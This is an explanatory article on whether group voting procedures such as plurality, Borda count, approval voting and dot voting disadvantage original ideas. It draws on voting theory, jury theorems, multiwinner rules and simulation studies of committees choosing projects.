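# Voting on Ideas in Creative Groups and Whether Majority Selection Suppresses Originality

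## What it means to choose ideas by vote

Idea selection is the stage of creative work at which a group decides which ideas to pursue. Product teams choose among sketches, venture capital firms among start-ups, and research funders among grant applications. They nearly always have more candidates than money, and their members disagree, so many of them vote, score or rank. A common worry is that these procedures favour conventional ideas, so that a strange proposal that two people love and the rest distrust will lose to one that nobody minds. Psychologists, economists and voting theorists have each studied parts of this worry, often using the same words with different meanings.

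### Producing ideas and picking them

Most research on creative groups has looked at how they produce ideas. Alex Osborn, an advertising man, popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, advising groups to produce as many ideas as possible and postpone all criticism. Researchers have since compared interactive groups, whose members generate ideas together, with nominal groups, whose members work alone and then pool their lists, and found that the nominal groups do better. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018) reports that four people talking together produce about half as many ideas as four working separately, partly because only one person can speak at a time.

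Osborn expected a longer list of ideas to lead to a better choice. Rietzschel's doctoral dissertation in psychology, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), pointed out that hardly anyone had checked. A group's choice can only be as good as the best ideas in its pool, which is the full set it selects from. Selection effectiveness is how good the chosen ideas are compared with those best ones. Picking a moderately good idea is very effective selection if the rest of the pool is poor, but very ineffective if the rest is excellent. So a group that ends up with a dull idea may have voted badly or may have had nothing better to vote for, and it's impossible to tell which from the result alone.

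### Original, feasible, valuable

Originality here means how unusual an idea is compared with other ideas for the same problem. Rietzschel asked students at the University of Amsterdam how to improve the teaching in their psychology department, and a trained rater scored every suggestion from 1 (familiar complaints and common suggestions) to 5 (rare or radical ones). Teaching courses in smaller groups was considered highly unoriginal, while using hypnosis to increase students' concentration and hiring aliens to teach the psychology of Homo sapiens were considered highly original. Some researchers instead count how many groups mention an idea. In a 2004 experiment by Faure, which Rietzschel describes, an idea was original if fewer than a tenth of the groups mentioned it.

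Feasibility is how easily people could carry an idea out. A stricter policy against mobile phones in exams scored well. Rietzschel's examples of unfeasible ideas in 2005 included making all course books available in digital form, which shows that feasibility depends on the date and the budget as well as on the idea.

The originality and feasibility scales overlap. Rietzschel's lowest originality score includes ideas that change the existing situation only slightly, and slight changes are also among the examples for the highest feasibility score. A small change therefore scores low on originality and high on feasibility partly by definition. When a study with scales like these finds that voters like feasible ideas and avoid original ones, some of that contrast may come from the scoring guide.

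Neither scale measures value, meaning how good the result would be if somebody carried the idea out. The idea of hypnotising students, for example, is not scored on whether they would concentrate better. As in most brainstorming research, Rietzschel counted an idea as high-quality if it scored above average on both originality and feasibility, so a useless idea can qualify if it is unusual and easy to carry out. Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) reviewed 90 studies in *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* and found that some called an idea creative if it was merely novel, while others also required it to be applicable, effective and possible to implement. They proposed scoring novelty, workability, relevance and specificity separately.

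The distinction between value and originality matters because an original idea may deserve to lose. If the students vote down hypnosis because it wouldn't work, the vote has served its purpose, but a researcher who measures only originality will still record a loss.

### Five voters and four ideas

Suppose five colleagues have to choose one of four ideas. Three of the ideas (S1, S2 and S3) are safe and similar to one another. The fourth, O, is odd.

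| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O | S1 | S2 | S3 |
| 2 | O | S1 | S3 | S2 |
| 3 | S1 | S2 | S3 | O |
| 4 | S2 | S1 | S3 | O |
| 5 | S3 | S1 | S2 | O |

Under plurality rule, each voter names one idea, and the idea with the most votes wins, even if it gets less than half of them. Suppose five people choose among one original idea, O, and three safe ones, S1, S2 and S3. If two vote for O and the other three each vote for a different safe idea, O wins, even though most of the voters wanted a safe idea.

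O was chosen without a majority. Majority rule lets an idea pass only if more than half of the voters support it, which here means at least three people. No idea has three first choices, so none passes. A majority of the group puts O last, and if the five voters compare O with one safe idea at a time, O loses every contest by 3 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls an option that loses all its head-to-head contests a Condorcet loser, after the eighteenth-century mathematician. It credits Condorcet's rival Borda with noticing in 1784 that plurality rule can elect such an option.

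Borda's own method, the Borda count, uses the whole ranking. Each rank earns points, in this case 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the idea with the most points wins. S1 wins with 11 points, S2 gets 7, and S3 and O tie for last with 6 each. Only one person ranks S1 first, but the other four all rank it second.

In approval voting, each voter supports as many ideas as they like, and the idea with the most support wins. The result depends on how many ideas each voter supports, even when their preferences stay the same. If all five voters support only their favourite, O wins, as it does under plurality rule. If they all support their top two, S1 wins with five votes, while O still has two.

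In averaging, which voting theorists call score voting, voters score every idea and the highest mean wins, so rankings alone don't determine the winner. Suppose voters 1 and 2 give O a 10 and the safe ideas 5, 4 and 3 in their order of preference, while the other three give their safe ideas 6, 5 and 4 and give O a 3. O wins with a mean of 5.8 against 5.2 for S1. But if those three give O a 0 instead, its mean drops to 4.0, below all the safe ideas. Averaging counts how strongly both sides feel, so an odd idea with passionate supporters can win if its opponents only mildly dislike it.

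Many design teams use dot voting. Each person places a fixed number of marks, usually stickers, on ideas displayed on a wall, usually in view of the others. Jedrzejewski (2018), in *Biases in Idea Screening*, studied the method among students under its other name, multivoting. The rules for placing marks vary. TU Delft's *Dot voting technique*, part of a toolkit for designing with children, gives each participant six stickers: three for the best idea, two for the next and one for the third. With four ideas, this is the Borda count, and S1 wins. If participants may put all six stickers on one idea, and everyone does, O wins with twelve.

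The same instructions recommend a special look at any idea that received three stickers from one person. This is a partial version of the champion rule, under which one strong supporter is enough for an idea to pass. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, in *Catching outliers*, found the rule in use at major venture capital firms, where a single partner can approve an early-stage investment, although the same firms use majority rule for later-stage ones. The firms say they do this to catch outliers, which makes sense if the values of young companies are heavy-tailed, that is, if a few rare successes account for much of the total value. O passes easily under a champion rule. So do S1, S2 and S3 if a first place counts as strong support, since each of them is somebody's favourite. Because several ideas can pass, a group that can pursue only one project still needs a way to choose among them.

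The example makes plurality rule look better than it is. O wins because similar safe ideas split the vote, while no other idea in the pool resembles O. Unusual ideas will often have this advantage, but their supporters can also split among several of them. If voter 2 had preferred a different unusual idea, O would have had one vote, like every other idea.

### Less original than what?

Saying that a vote suppresses originality requires a baseline for comparison, and researchers have used several. The simplest is the pool's average. Researchers score every idea for originality and check whether the chosen ones fall below the mean. Random selection would match the average in the long run, so a result clearly below it means that something is working against originality. This is a weak test, because a group can pass it and still leave out its most original ideas.

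A stricter test compares a group's choices with the best ideas available. In a 2003 manuscript that Rietzschel discusses, Putman and Paulus divided the average originality of the five ideas a group chose by the average originality of the five most original ideas it could have chosen, so a group that found all five would score 1. Rietzschel found this ratio hard to interpret, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose a group chooses from ten ideas with originality scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and picks three that score 1, 2 and 4. Its choices average 2.3, compared with 1.9 for all ten ideas and 3.7 for the best three. The ratio is 0.64, which is better than the 0.52 or so expected from a random draw, although it looks poor on its own. The group has beaten chance but missed the most original idea, and whether that counts as suppression depends on the baseline. In *Discerning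 creativity*, Baer and Zhang use the best available ideas as the baseline when they write that groups gravitate towards mediocre ideas although better ones are there to choose. By "better" they mean both more novel and more useful, so their criticism is not only about originality.

Neither comparison measures the effect of the voting rule, which requires a baseline of what another rule would have chosen. In the five-voter case, the Borda count suppresses originality relative to plurality rule, because it picks S1 from the same rankings from which plurality rule picks O. This comparison bears most directly on majority selection, and it is easy to make, since anyone with a full set of rankings can recount them. But voters may vote differently once the rule changes. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) discusses Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm that wanted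 to invest in more companies and so let one committee member's yes vote trigger an investment. A lower threshold makes it easier for a project to pass, but it also makes each member less inclined to vote yes, an opposing effect that a recount of old ballots would miss.

### Four possible causes

If the chosen ideas are less original than they might have been, one explanation is the voters' tastes. Voters may recognise an original idea but prefer another because they care more about whether it can be done or whether they would like the result. Paulus and colleagues note a strong bias towards feasible ideas in organisations, and Jedrzejewski cites experiments by Rietzschel and others in which people mostly chose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. If taste is the only cause, a new voting rule won't help much. If all five colleagues had ranked O last, it would have lost under both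 plurality rule and the Borda count. It also isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong, since the voters may be right about which idea is worth more.

Another explanation is that voters want the best idea but misjudge which one it is. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, describe how people commonly underestimate the originality of truly novel ideas. This would hurt such ideas in a vote for the most original idea, but mistakes about value matter more when people vote for the most valuable one. To tell misjudgment from taste, researchers have to ask people how they judge each idea as well as which one they choose. The experiment in *Do you see what I see?* (2025) did this by treating the recognition and selection of novel ideas as separate steps. Expertise helped with both, while being given the role of decision-maker was a hindrance.

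Judges' errors can also be random rather than biased against originality. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, model a judge's impression of a project as its true quality plus noise, which grows as the project moves away from what the judge knows. Judgments of unusual ideas may well be noisier, if such ideas tend to fall outside everybody's expertise. The effect of this noise depends on the rule for combining judgments. In one of their simulated cases, three judges assess three projects whose true qualities are 3, 2 and 1. Two judges score the best project at 7.1 and 4.4, but the third, badly mistaken, scores it at −11.7. Averaging gives that project −0.07 and selects the second-best one, which every judge scores at 2.0. The Borda count selects the best project, because a judge can do no worse to a project than rank it last.

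The voting rule can also affect the outcome when nobody has made an error. The five colleagues' opinions are fixed and sincere, but whether O wins depends on how those opinions are combined.

Voters can also influence one another. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among political organisations. When they could see polls beforehand, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, at the expense of the less popular ones. The options were not creative ideas, but a wall of stickers works something like a running poll, and Jedrzejewski suggests that voters may find an idea with early dots less risky to choose. This influence helps whichever idea is ahead, conventional or not. If the five colleagues vote aloud under plurality rule and voter 3 starts by naming S1, voters 4 and 5, who both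 rank S1 second, may join in, giving S1 a true majority of three. If voters 1 and 2 speak first, O has a two-vote lead before anyone has mentioned a safe idea.

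## What voting theory predicts about unusual proposals

Voting theory treats error and differences in taste separately. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to voters who seek a right answer and sometimes get it wrong, while the median voter theorem applies to voters who know what they want but disagree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published his theorem in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. An odd number of people vote independently, and each has the same probability p of being right. If p is greater than one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. The probability that a majority of n voters is right is

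$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With eleven voters the figure is about 0.753.

By the same arithmetic, if people misjudge some class of ideas more often than not, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each person is right with probability p = 0.4, a majority vote among three people is right with probability 0.352, and among eleven with probability about 0.247. One person picked at random would do better than either group.

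The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who are usually right can still be usually wrong about particular kinds of question, such as court cases in which lying witnesses seem honest. A group can be in this position without noticing. Suppose one in ten unusual proposals at a company is good, and nobody can tell which. The employees are wary, and each approves any given proposal with probability 0.4. Because most of the proposals are bad, each employee is right 58% of the time, which on average satisfies Condorcet's condition.

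| Voters | Decisions that are right | Good unusual ideas approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 40% |
| 3 | 62% | 35% |
| 11 | 70% | 25% |
| Very many | nearly 90% | almost none |

If employees cannot tell which proposals are good but usually vote no, the majority rejects nearly everything as the group grows. It also becomes more accurate, because most proposals are bad. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that covers such cases. Its main condition is that voters are competent at least as often as they are incompetent to the same degree. The majority's accuracy then rises with group size up to a limit, which in this example is the share of proposals that are bad.

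*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that simple majority rule makes the fewest possible errors if the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. But probably fewer than half of unusual ideas are good. If one in ten is good, and each of eleven voters judges good and bad ideas correctly with probability 0.6, the group makes the fewest errors by requiring nine yes votes, which is even harder on unusual ideas than a simple majority. This threshold treats missing a good idea and backing a bad one as equally bad. If missing a good idea is nine times as bad, a simple majority is best again, and if it is far worse than that, fewer than half the votes should be enough.

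There is some reason to expect p to be low for ideas that are both unusual and good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "incredible truths", which are hard to recognise because they are so specific. A climate panel may easily see that temperatures will rise but will struggle to recognise that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is true. The claim that one particular proposal out of two hundred will be the great success is similarly specific. This is only an analogy, though, so researchers have to measure p for unusual ideas.

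Condorcet's theorem also assumes that votes are independent. Even in a secret ballot, voters who never speak to one another may make the same mistakes because they had the same training or read the same report. Ten chemists voting on a biologist's solution to a chemical problem may supply little more information than one chemist. If they always vote alike, the majority is right exactly as often as each chemist, so a larger group neither improves accuracy at p = 0.6 nor reduces it at p = 0.4.

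*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that real electorates rarely meet all the assumptions. Theorists have relaxed the assumption that voters are equally able. If votes are independent and the voters' average p is above one half, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, although adding weak judges to a small group can make it less accurate.

Most groups choose among more than two ideas. In 2001, List and Goodin extended Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality rule, under which the best idea can win without a majority. Each voter only has to be more likely to name it than to name any other single idea. If each member of a very large crowd has a 4% chance of naming the best of a hundred ideas, and at most a 3% chance of naming any other, the best idea will almost certainly win. But if a familiar idea has a 5% chance, it will almost certainly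 win instead.

Outstanding ideas are harder for a panel to score correctly than middling ones. Morreau proved in 2021 that the median grade from a large panel will almost certainly be correct if the judges are independent, equally able and not too biased. The difference between each judge's chances of grading too high and too low must be smaller than the chance of grading exactly right. If an idea deserves 3 out of 5, errors in both directions can cancel out, so the panel can succeed even if each judge is right only a fifth of the time. If an idea deserves 5, every wrong grade is too low, so each judge must give it a 5 more than half the time to meet the condition. Terrible ideas have the same problem, but it matters less because a group is unlikely to choose an idea whether it scores 1 or 2.

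### The median voter theorem

The economist Duncan Black published the median voter theorem in 1948. In his model, voters make no errors but have different favourites, and the options lie along a line. For ideas, the line could run from 0 (the most conventional) to 10 (the most radical). On each side of a voter's favourite, the voter likes ideas less the further those ideas are from it. Black called such preferences single-peaked because a graph of them has one peak. If the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median (middle) voter beats every other idea in a head-to-head majority vote.

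Suppose a committee's five members have their favourite ideas at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 on a scale from conventional to radical. The idea at 4 beats anything more radical because the members at 1, 3 and 4 all prefer it. It also beats anything more conventional because the members at 4, 8 and 9 prefer it. The two most radical members would have the same influence if their favourites were at 5 and 6, or both at 10. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the 1948 paper, notes that the shape of the members' preference curves makes no difference either. Passionate support for a radical idea therefore counts for no more than mild support. No faction can get a result it likes better by voting insincerely.

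The median voter theorem predicts that the median member's favourite idea will win, and that idea needn't be conventional. If the five members of a design studio have favourites at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a scale of originality, the idea at 8 wins. An idea at the far end of the group's range can win only if more than half the members favour it most.

A real pool of ideas may not contain the median voter's favourite. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that if voters judge ideas purely by distance, the idea nearer to the median voter wins each contest. If the first committee has only two ideas, at 1 and at 8, it will choose the one at 1, which is three steps from the median voter instead of four. The group loses originality because the pool has no idea closer to the median voter, and a different voting rule might not help.

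Requiring more than a simple majority protects the current plan. If the first committee needs four votes out of five to replace its current plan, no proposal can defeat a plan anywhere from 3 to 8. A committee whose current plan is at 3 will keep it, even though three of its five members prefer the idea at 4.

Everything so far assumes that each person's preferences have a single peak. But some people would be happy with either a radical change or none, and see no point in a half-hearted one, so their preferences have two peaks. Call a conventional idea A, a moderate one B and a radical one C, and let three voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. The third voter's preferences have two peaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses these rankings to introduce the difficulties of collective choice. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every idea loses to another.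 The radical idea wins if the group votes first between A and B and then puts the winner against C, but the conventional idea wins if the group starts with B and C.

Single-peaked preferences guarantee an unbeaten idea, but a group can have an unbeaten idea without them. In the earlier five-voter example, S1 beats every other idea even though the ballots aren't single-peaked along any ordering of the ideas. No such ordering exists because O, S2 and S3 each come last among those three on at least one ballot.

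The other difficulty is that ideas differ in more than one way. If members care about cost as well as originality, each member's favourite is a point on a plane. If three colleagues' favourites form an equilateral triangle, the idea at the centre loses to an idea halfway between any two of them, because the halfway idea is closer to both of those favourites. Every other compromise also loses to something. Miller explains that an unbeaten idea on a plane normally requires the voters' favourites to pair off on exactly opposite sides of it, which almost never happens. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without this symmetry, some series of majority votes leads from any point to any other. A chair who knew everyone's preferences, and could count on them to vote accordingly, could in principle steer a committee to any idea, however extreme.

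Miller thinks people have made too much of this. He draws the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favourites in half, and calls its radius r. An idea always loses to a rival that is more than 2r closer to the centre of the circle, so each vote can take the group at most 2r further from the centre. Miller expects the circle to be small usually, in which case reaching a remote idea takes a long series of votes that jump back and forth across the plane. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that under certain conditions no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite if replacing it takes a 64% majority. Voting therefore still pulls groups towards the middle when ideas differ in several ways, though less strongly.

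### Shortlists

A group that can pursue several ideas has less need to settle on a compromise, but much depends on how it chooses them. On the five-voter ballots, S1 and S2 have the two highest Borda totals. Adding S2 to a list that already includes S1 benefits only voter 4, because the other four voters prefer S1 to S2.

The Chamberlin-Courant rule takes account of this overlap. It credits each voter only with their favourite idea on the list, and chooses the list with the highest total. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls that favourite the voter's representative. With Borda points, the best lists of two are these:

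| Shortlist | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 and O | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| S1 and S2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| S1 and S3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| S2 and O | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

S1 and O win by 13 points to 12. O gets onto the list even though three voters rank it last, because S1 represents those three and their dislike of O no longer counts.

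Voting theorists often recommend the rule for choosing "diverse" committees. *Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) states that the word has no clear definition, but that researchers usually mean a committee on which as many voters as possible have a member they rank highly. Diversity in this sense refers to the voters' tastes. An unusual idea benefits only if some voters love it, and an ordinary idea that a minority loves benefits just as much. If voters 1 and 2 had loved a second kind of safe idea, the rule would have protected that one.

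The difference between the two kinds of list is clearest when voters fall into separate camps. If twelve people approve of three safe ideas, five others approve of an odd one and another three approve of a very odd one, a shortlist of the three most approved ideas contains only the safe ones. The approval version of Chamberlin-Courant, which maximises the number of voters with at least one approved idea on the list, takes one idea from each camp. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) places these two methods at opposite ends of a spectrum. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) proves that, within a broad class of methods that score each voter's approvals, approval Chamberlin-Courant is the only non-trivial one that always gives each of the largest camps a place, up to the length of the list. It would still leave the very odd idea off a shortlist of two.

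Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, describe diversity and individual excellence as opposing aims and place other rules between them. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) classifies the Borda count under individual excellence and Chamberlin-Courant under both diversity and proportionality, but cautions that these categories are subjective.

Chamberlin-Courant is also harder to compute than a Borda count. A pool of a hundred ideas has about 17 trillion possible shortlists of ten. One shortcut is to pick the best single idea and then keep adding whichever idea raises the total most. On the five ballots, this picks S1 and then O. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2021) proves that the shortcut always reaches at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best possible score for a list of k ideas.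 That guarantee is two thirds for a list of five and 80% for a list of nine.

### A list that contains the best idea

Many groups make a shortlist so that they can test its ideas and keep one. Whether a varied shortlist is best for them depends on why the voters disagree.

*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) starts from EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules. A laboratory could make only a few designs each week, and players chose them by voting for their favourites. The biochemists would end up using only one design, so as long as the selection included a great one, the quality of the others hardly mattered.

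Their model assumes that the options have a true order of quality, which nobody can see, and that each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of it. A voter orders any two options correctly with probability p, which is above one half, and a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with every pair it gets wrong. The task is to find the k options most likely to include the best one.

Only one option can be the best, so the chance that a list contains it is the sum of each listed option's chance of being the best. The ideal list is therefore the k options with the highest individual chances, regardless of how varied they are. Calculating those chances is computationally hard in general, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that when the votes are very noisy, the ideal list is the k options with the highest Borda totals.

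They also ran 10,000 simulations of each setting. With ten options, ten voters and p = 0.55, the Borda count clearly beat plurality rule, voting for k favourites and several more elaborate methods, and its results nearly matched the best achievable. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller because most methods did well. They concluded that EteRNA could gain a lot by switching to Borda scores, based on partial rankings or pairwise comparisons, since nobody can rank thousands of designs.

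For the five-voter ballots, their model gives S1 and S2 a higher chance of including the best idea than S1 and O at every noise level, but the difference can be small. With p = 0.6, the chance of being the best idea is about 63% for S1, 15% for S2, 12% for O and 10% for S3. The chance that a pair includes the best idea is then 78% for S1 and S2 and 76% for S1 and O. A group that listed O instead of S2 for some other reason would lower its chance of including the best idea by two percentage points.

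The model treats the two first places for O as mistakes because it assumes that every voter is equally reliable and that only one order is true. Equal reliability is a strong assumption for unusual ideas, which may draw on knowledge that only a few members have. Still, in Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, where judges differ in expertise, adding up ranks also often does better than averaging scores or counting approvals.

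### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way for a group to use knowledge that only a few voters have, without first identifying those voters. They argue that ordinary voting favours shallow information that everybody shares over novel or specialised knowledge. In their method, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

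Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say no also expect most people to say yes. The predicted yes vote is therefore very high, the actual vote falls short of it, and the method picks no.

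An example with two possible worlds shows why this should work. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60% of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say yes. The voters know both percentages but not which world they live in. If the two worlds seem equally likely at first, a voter whose evidence points to yes will put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60% and predict 78% yes votes. A voter whose evidence points to no will put it at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction in the real world is about 73%, but only 60% say yes, so no is the surprisingly popular answer and the method picks it, while majority rule picks yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be about 77% and 90% would say yes, so both methods would pick yes.

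Asking people how confident they are does not always reveal which answer is correct. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce the same votes and the same confidence levels, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most of the average predictions were close to an even split and left few chances to overturn a majority.

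The art study comes closest to the problem of unusual proposals. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students at MIT guessed the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but their majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues point out that a low guess isn't necessarily a mistake, since expensive works are rare and it is sensible for each person to consider that. But a vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter, as happened with the wary employees. In effect, the surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high verdict from 50% to about 25%. However, price doesn't measure originality, and the study doesn't show that the expensive works were the unusual ones.

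A group choosing among ideas would first run into practical problems. With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so comparing votes with predictions may not identify a single winner. Prelec and colleagues have a more complicated formula for this, and *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) also covers questions with any number of possible answers. Predicting whole rankings is impractical because ten ideas have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses partial votes and predictions. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) stresses that the original method assumes non-strategic voters, but someone who wants an idea to win could dishonestly predict that hardly anyone will support it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment scheme that rewards honest answers.

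The deeper problem is that the quality of many ideas cannot be checked. Prelec and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method works with questions whose answers nobody can verify, including panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. But they tested it only on questions with known answers, such as a biopsy result or a market price. The two-worlds argument requires a fact whose truth changes how people vote, and voters who know roughly by how much. Colleagues who have never seen a similar idea can hardly know how the vote would go if the idea were good.

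The surprisingly popular method also has trouble with matters of taste. If everyone expects 10% of students to want hypnosis in lectures and 20% do, hypnosis is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that more students want it than people expected. An organiser can test the method on questions about state capitals by looking up the answers. Without an answer to check against, the organiser can't tell whether a surprisingly popular proposal reflects hidden knowledge or a taste that people underestimated.

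### What the theorems assume about voters

Theorems can establish which idea each voting rule will choose from a given set of ballots, and what no rule of a certain kind can guarantee. If a group's preferences are single-peaked and the middle idea wins, the most radical idea's loss can be explained without assuming prejudice or error. But the jury theorem can't be used to determine p, the probability that a voter judges correctly. That has to be estimated separately, and a high average p across all ideas is weak evidence that p is high for unusual ones.

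Most of these results also assume that people vote honestly, but that isn't always the best strategy, even when everyone wants the correct result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are evenly split, and then four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so she may decide to vote for innocence herself. The same reasoning could lead a committee member not to support a strange proposal she likes. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that many real voters reason like this, partly because people often care about expressing their sincere opinion.

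The jury theorem assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. A proposal for a new drug has one, since the drug will either work or not. A theme for the office party may have no correct answer beyond what the staff enjoy, in which case it makes little sense to call the majority mistaken. Most creative proposals probably lie between the two.

What the two first-place votes for O mean depends on such assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues' model treats them as noise. Chamberlin-Courant treats them as a taste that deserves a place on the list. Under the surprisingly popular method, they might be a sign of knowledge if the other voters expected O to have no supporters. The ballots are identical in all three cases, so finding out which interpretation is right requires asking the two voters for their reasons or trying O.

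## Models of committees that must back a few uncertain projects

The surest way to find out whether an odd idea is good is to try it, but trials cost money and most organisations can afford only a few. Management researchers and economists have built models of committees in this position. The modeller sets each project's true quality, adds errors to the judges' impressions, and counts how many good projects each voting rule rejects. Real committees can hardly ever make this count, because they don't find out how the projects they rejected would have turned out.

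### Approving projects one at a time

Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, modelled a committee that accepts or rejects each project separately and has no budget limit. Each project has a quality (the payoff it would bring) and a type (its position on a line of fields of knowledge). Each judge's expertise is a point on the same line, and judges assess projects more accurately when they are closer to their expertise.

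Böttcher and Klingebiel started from this model and report that majority voting usually led to better decisions in it than averaging did. Voting suits the task because the committee only has to decide whether a project is better than nothing. A judge who thinks a project will lose a little and a judge who thinks it will lose a lot both vote no, so a large error does no more damage than a small one. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns the same kind of yes-or-no decision.

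Majority approval also lets through many projects. In the standard case, good and bad projects are equally common and judges err equally in both directions, so a majority approves half of the projects. An organisation with a hundred proposals and money for ten would still have to choose ten of the fifty or so approved.

### Ten projects out of a hundred

Böttcher and Klingebiel added the budget. In their main case three judges look at 100 projects and the organisation funds 10. Judge j's impression of project i is

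$$q'_{ij} = q_i + \eta_{ij}, \qquad \eta_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, |t_i - e_j|)$$

Here q is the project's true quality (from −5 to 5), t is its type (from 0 to 10), and e is the judge's expertise. The noise η averages zero, and its standard deviation is the distance between type and expertise. A judge with expertise 5 sees the quality of a type-5 project without error. For a type-10 project, the same judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5, so about one impression in three is off by more than 5 points, half the range of quality. The judges don't confer or vote strategically.

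Approval voting does badly in this model because it produces many ties. Each judge approves every project that seems to have positive quality, and the ten projects with the most approvals get funded. Three judges can produce only four totals, from zero votes to three. When all three had the same expertise, an average of 31 projects got all three votes. The model breaks ties at random, so even a project that every judge approved had only about a one in three chance of funding. When the judges' expertise was spread as widely as the model allows, 23 projects still tied at the top. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest that limiting each judge to ten approvals would partly solve the problem.

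Scores and ranks carry more information. In 200,000 simulated runs with three identical judges of expertise 5, the ten projects chosen by the Borda count included the best of the hundred about 63% of the time, compared with about 58% for averaging. The difference arises because one badly mistaken judge can mislead averaging, as in the earlier three-project example.

| Project | True quality | Type | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Approvals | Mean score | Borda points |
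| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7.1 | −11.7 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.07 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 | 1 | −0.13 | 2 |

The judges agree about project 2 because it lies in their own field. Projects 1 and 3 are as far from that field as a project can be, and their scores vary widely. Approval voting also picks project 2, by three votes to two. Some of the scores are impossible, since no project is worth more than 5 or less than −5. Averaging still fails when the scores are trimmed to that range, because project 1 then has a mean of about 1.5, which is below project 2's.

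Ranking limits how much one judge's high score can help a project, just as it limits how much a low score can hurt one. Suppose one judge gives project A a 5 and the other two give it a 1, while all three give project B a 2. Averaging picks A, with a mean of 2.3. The Borda count picks B by two points to one, however high the first judge scores A. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model this is usually an advantage, because an outlying score is usually a mistake. But if the first judge is the only one who understands A, the Borda count overrides the committee's most useful opinion.

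The Borda count's advantage also depends on the size of the committee. With more than about ten judges, errors cancel well enough that averaging does better, and with 1,000 judges averaging is about 3% better. Averaging also does better if three identical judges must pick one project from a list of fewer than about ten, or if the budget covers a large share of the list.

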